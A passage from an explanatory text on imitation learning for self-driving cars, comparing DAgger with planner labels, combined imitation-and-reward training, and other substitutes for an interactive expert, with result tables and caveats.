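The tests covered seven roundabouts, intersections and merging areas. Cloning succeeded in 56% of cases on average. After ten rounds of DAgger, success rose to 84% with the first way of selecting states and 85% with the discriminator. At the roundabout where cloning did worst, success rose from 39% to 83% with the first method and 87% with the discriminator. Collisions with kerbs almost disappeared. Most of the remaining failures were collisions with other cars, some of which hit the learner from behind because they could not react. Most of the improvement came in the first five rounds,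 and performance later fell slightly at some locations.

These results show that a planner can provide useful labels in place of a person, but they do not show how the two compare. They also do not show how much of the gain comes from labelling the learner's own states, because they include no policy trained on the planner's labels for states that human drivers had reached.

The planner is also a privileged expert, so it may brake for a car that has not yet pulled out, when the learner has no sign that it will. The labels are only as good as the planner's cost function, which has to specify the behavior a human driver would otherwise have demonstrated.

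### Adding a reward

A reward allows the learner to improve in states for which nobody has provided an action. Lu and colleagues at Waymo trained a driving policy to maximise

E[Σₜ γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ)] + λ E[ln π(a|s)].

The first term is the expected reward from the learner's own simulated driving, where γ is slightly below 1 and gives later rewards less weight. The second is the usual imitation objective on recorded human driving, and λ sets its weight. Both terms guide the policy in states like those in the recordings, but only the reward guides it in unfamiliar states.

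The reward is zero when the car is at least a metre from other vehicles and from the edge of the road. At 0.4 metres from another car, the penalty is 0.6. Leaving the road by a metre or more gives the maximum off-road penalty of 2. The reward does not have to describe natural driving, because the imitation term encourages it.

The researchers divided their San Francisco recordings into 6.4 million ten-second segments for training. Another model rated each segment by how likely one of Waymo's planning programs was to crash or nearly crash in it. These ratings determined which segments counted as difficult in training and testing. A run failed if the car hit anything or left the road. The table shows results for policies trained on the most difficult 10% of segments.

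| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all test segments | Distance covered, relative to the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Adversarial imitation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation and reward | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

On the hardest segments, the combination had 38% fewer failures than adversarial imitation, the figure the paper highlights, and 55% fewer than plain cloning. But over all segments, adversarial imitation did slightly better. The combined policy also covered less distance than either form of imitation, so some of its safety may have come from driving more slowly. A separate test found that a small reward for progress increased the distance considerably without a major loss of safety.

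The choice of training data also mattered. A policy cloned from all the training segments failed in 9.7% of the hardest tests, compared with 5.8% for one cloned from only the most difficult tenth of the segments. Selecting difficult examples therefore cut failures on these tests by about 41%, without giving the policy any reward or practice.

The other road users in the simulator again repeated recorded movements, which affected the results. The researchers examined 40 failures of the combined policy, and in 15 of them another vehicle had hit the car because the car was no longer where the human driver had been. This happened in only six of 40 failures with adversarial imitation. Drivers who could react might avoid some of these crashes, but they might also react in ways that caused others.

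Lu and colleagues trained a model on the consequences of its own driving, which is called closed-loop training. Waymo's 2025 account of its Critic describes a related process but gives no comparison with a model trained only on human driving. The 2026 tests by Gao and colleagues compared finished models rather than training methods, so they also don't show how much closed-loop training helps.

### Comparisons with DAgger

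Direct comparisons with DAgger exist mainly for disturbed demonstrations, and all of them used programs as experts. DART matched DAgger on four simulated robots. In Prakash and colleagues' city-driving experiments, three rounds of plain DAgger did no better in the training conditions than cloning from disturbed demonstrations. Most of the other substitutes have been shown only to improve on cloning, which does not show how they would compare with a responsive expert.

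Mistakes during training are harmless in a simulator, but no substitute for the expert makes mistakes recoverable after deployment. The table therefore omits recoverability and lists which of the other conditions each method does not require.

| Substitute | What it no longer needs | What it needs instead | Test against DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted images (ALVINN) | Permission to run the learner, expert queries | Known corrections | None |
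| Noise during demonstrations (DART) | Permission to run the learner, labels given without control | An expert who can work safely under disturbance | Equal on four simulated robots, none with human experts |
| Synthetic mistakes (*ChauffeurNet*) | Permission to run the learner, expert queries | Known corrections and sound penalties | None |
| Nearest demonstrations (Pfeifer and colleagues) | Permission to run the learner, expert queries | Recordings close to the learner's states | Headline gains are over cloning |
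| Reweighting (ALICE) | Permission to run the learner on the real task, expert queries | A faithful simulator and coverage of the learner's states | None in the main experiments |
| Adversarial imitation (GAIL) | Permission to run the learner on the real task, expert queries | A faithful simulator and coverage of the learner's states | None in the motorway study |
| Planner's labels (Yin and colleagues) | Permission to run the learner on the real task, a human expert | A faithful simulator and a sound cost function | Uses DAgger itself, but has no comparison with human labels |
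| Imitation and reward (Lu and colleagues) | Permission to run the learner on the real task, expert queries, an expert it can copy exactly | A faithful simulator and a sound reward | None |
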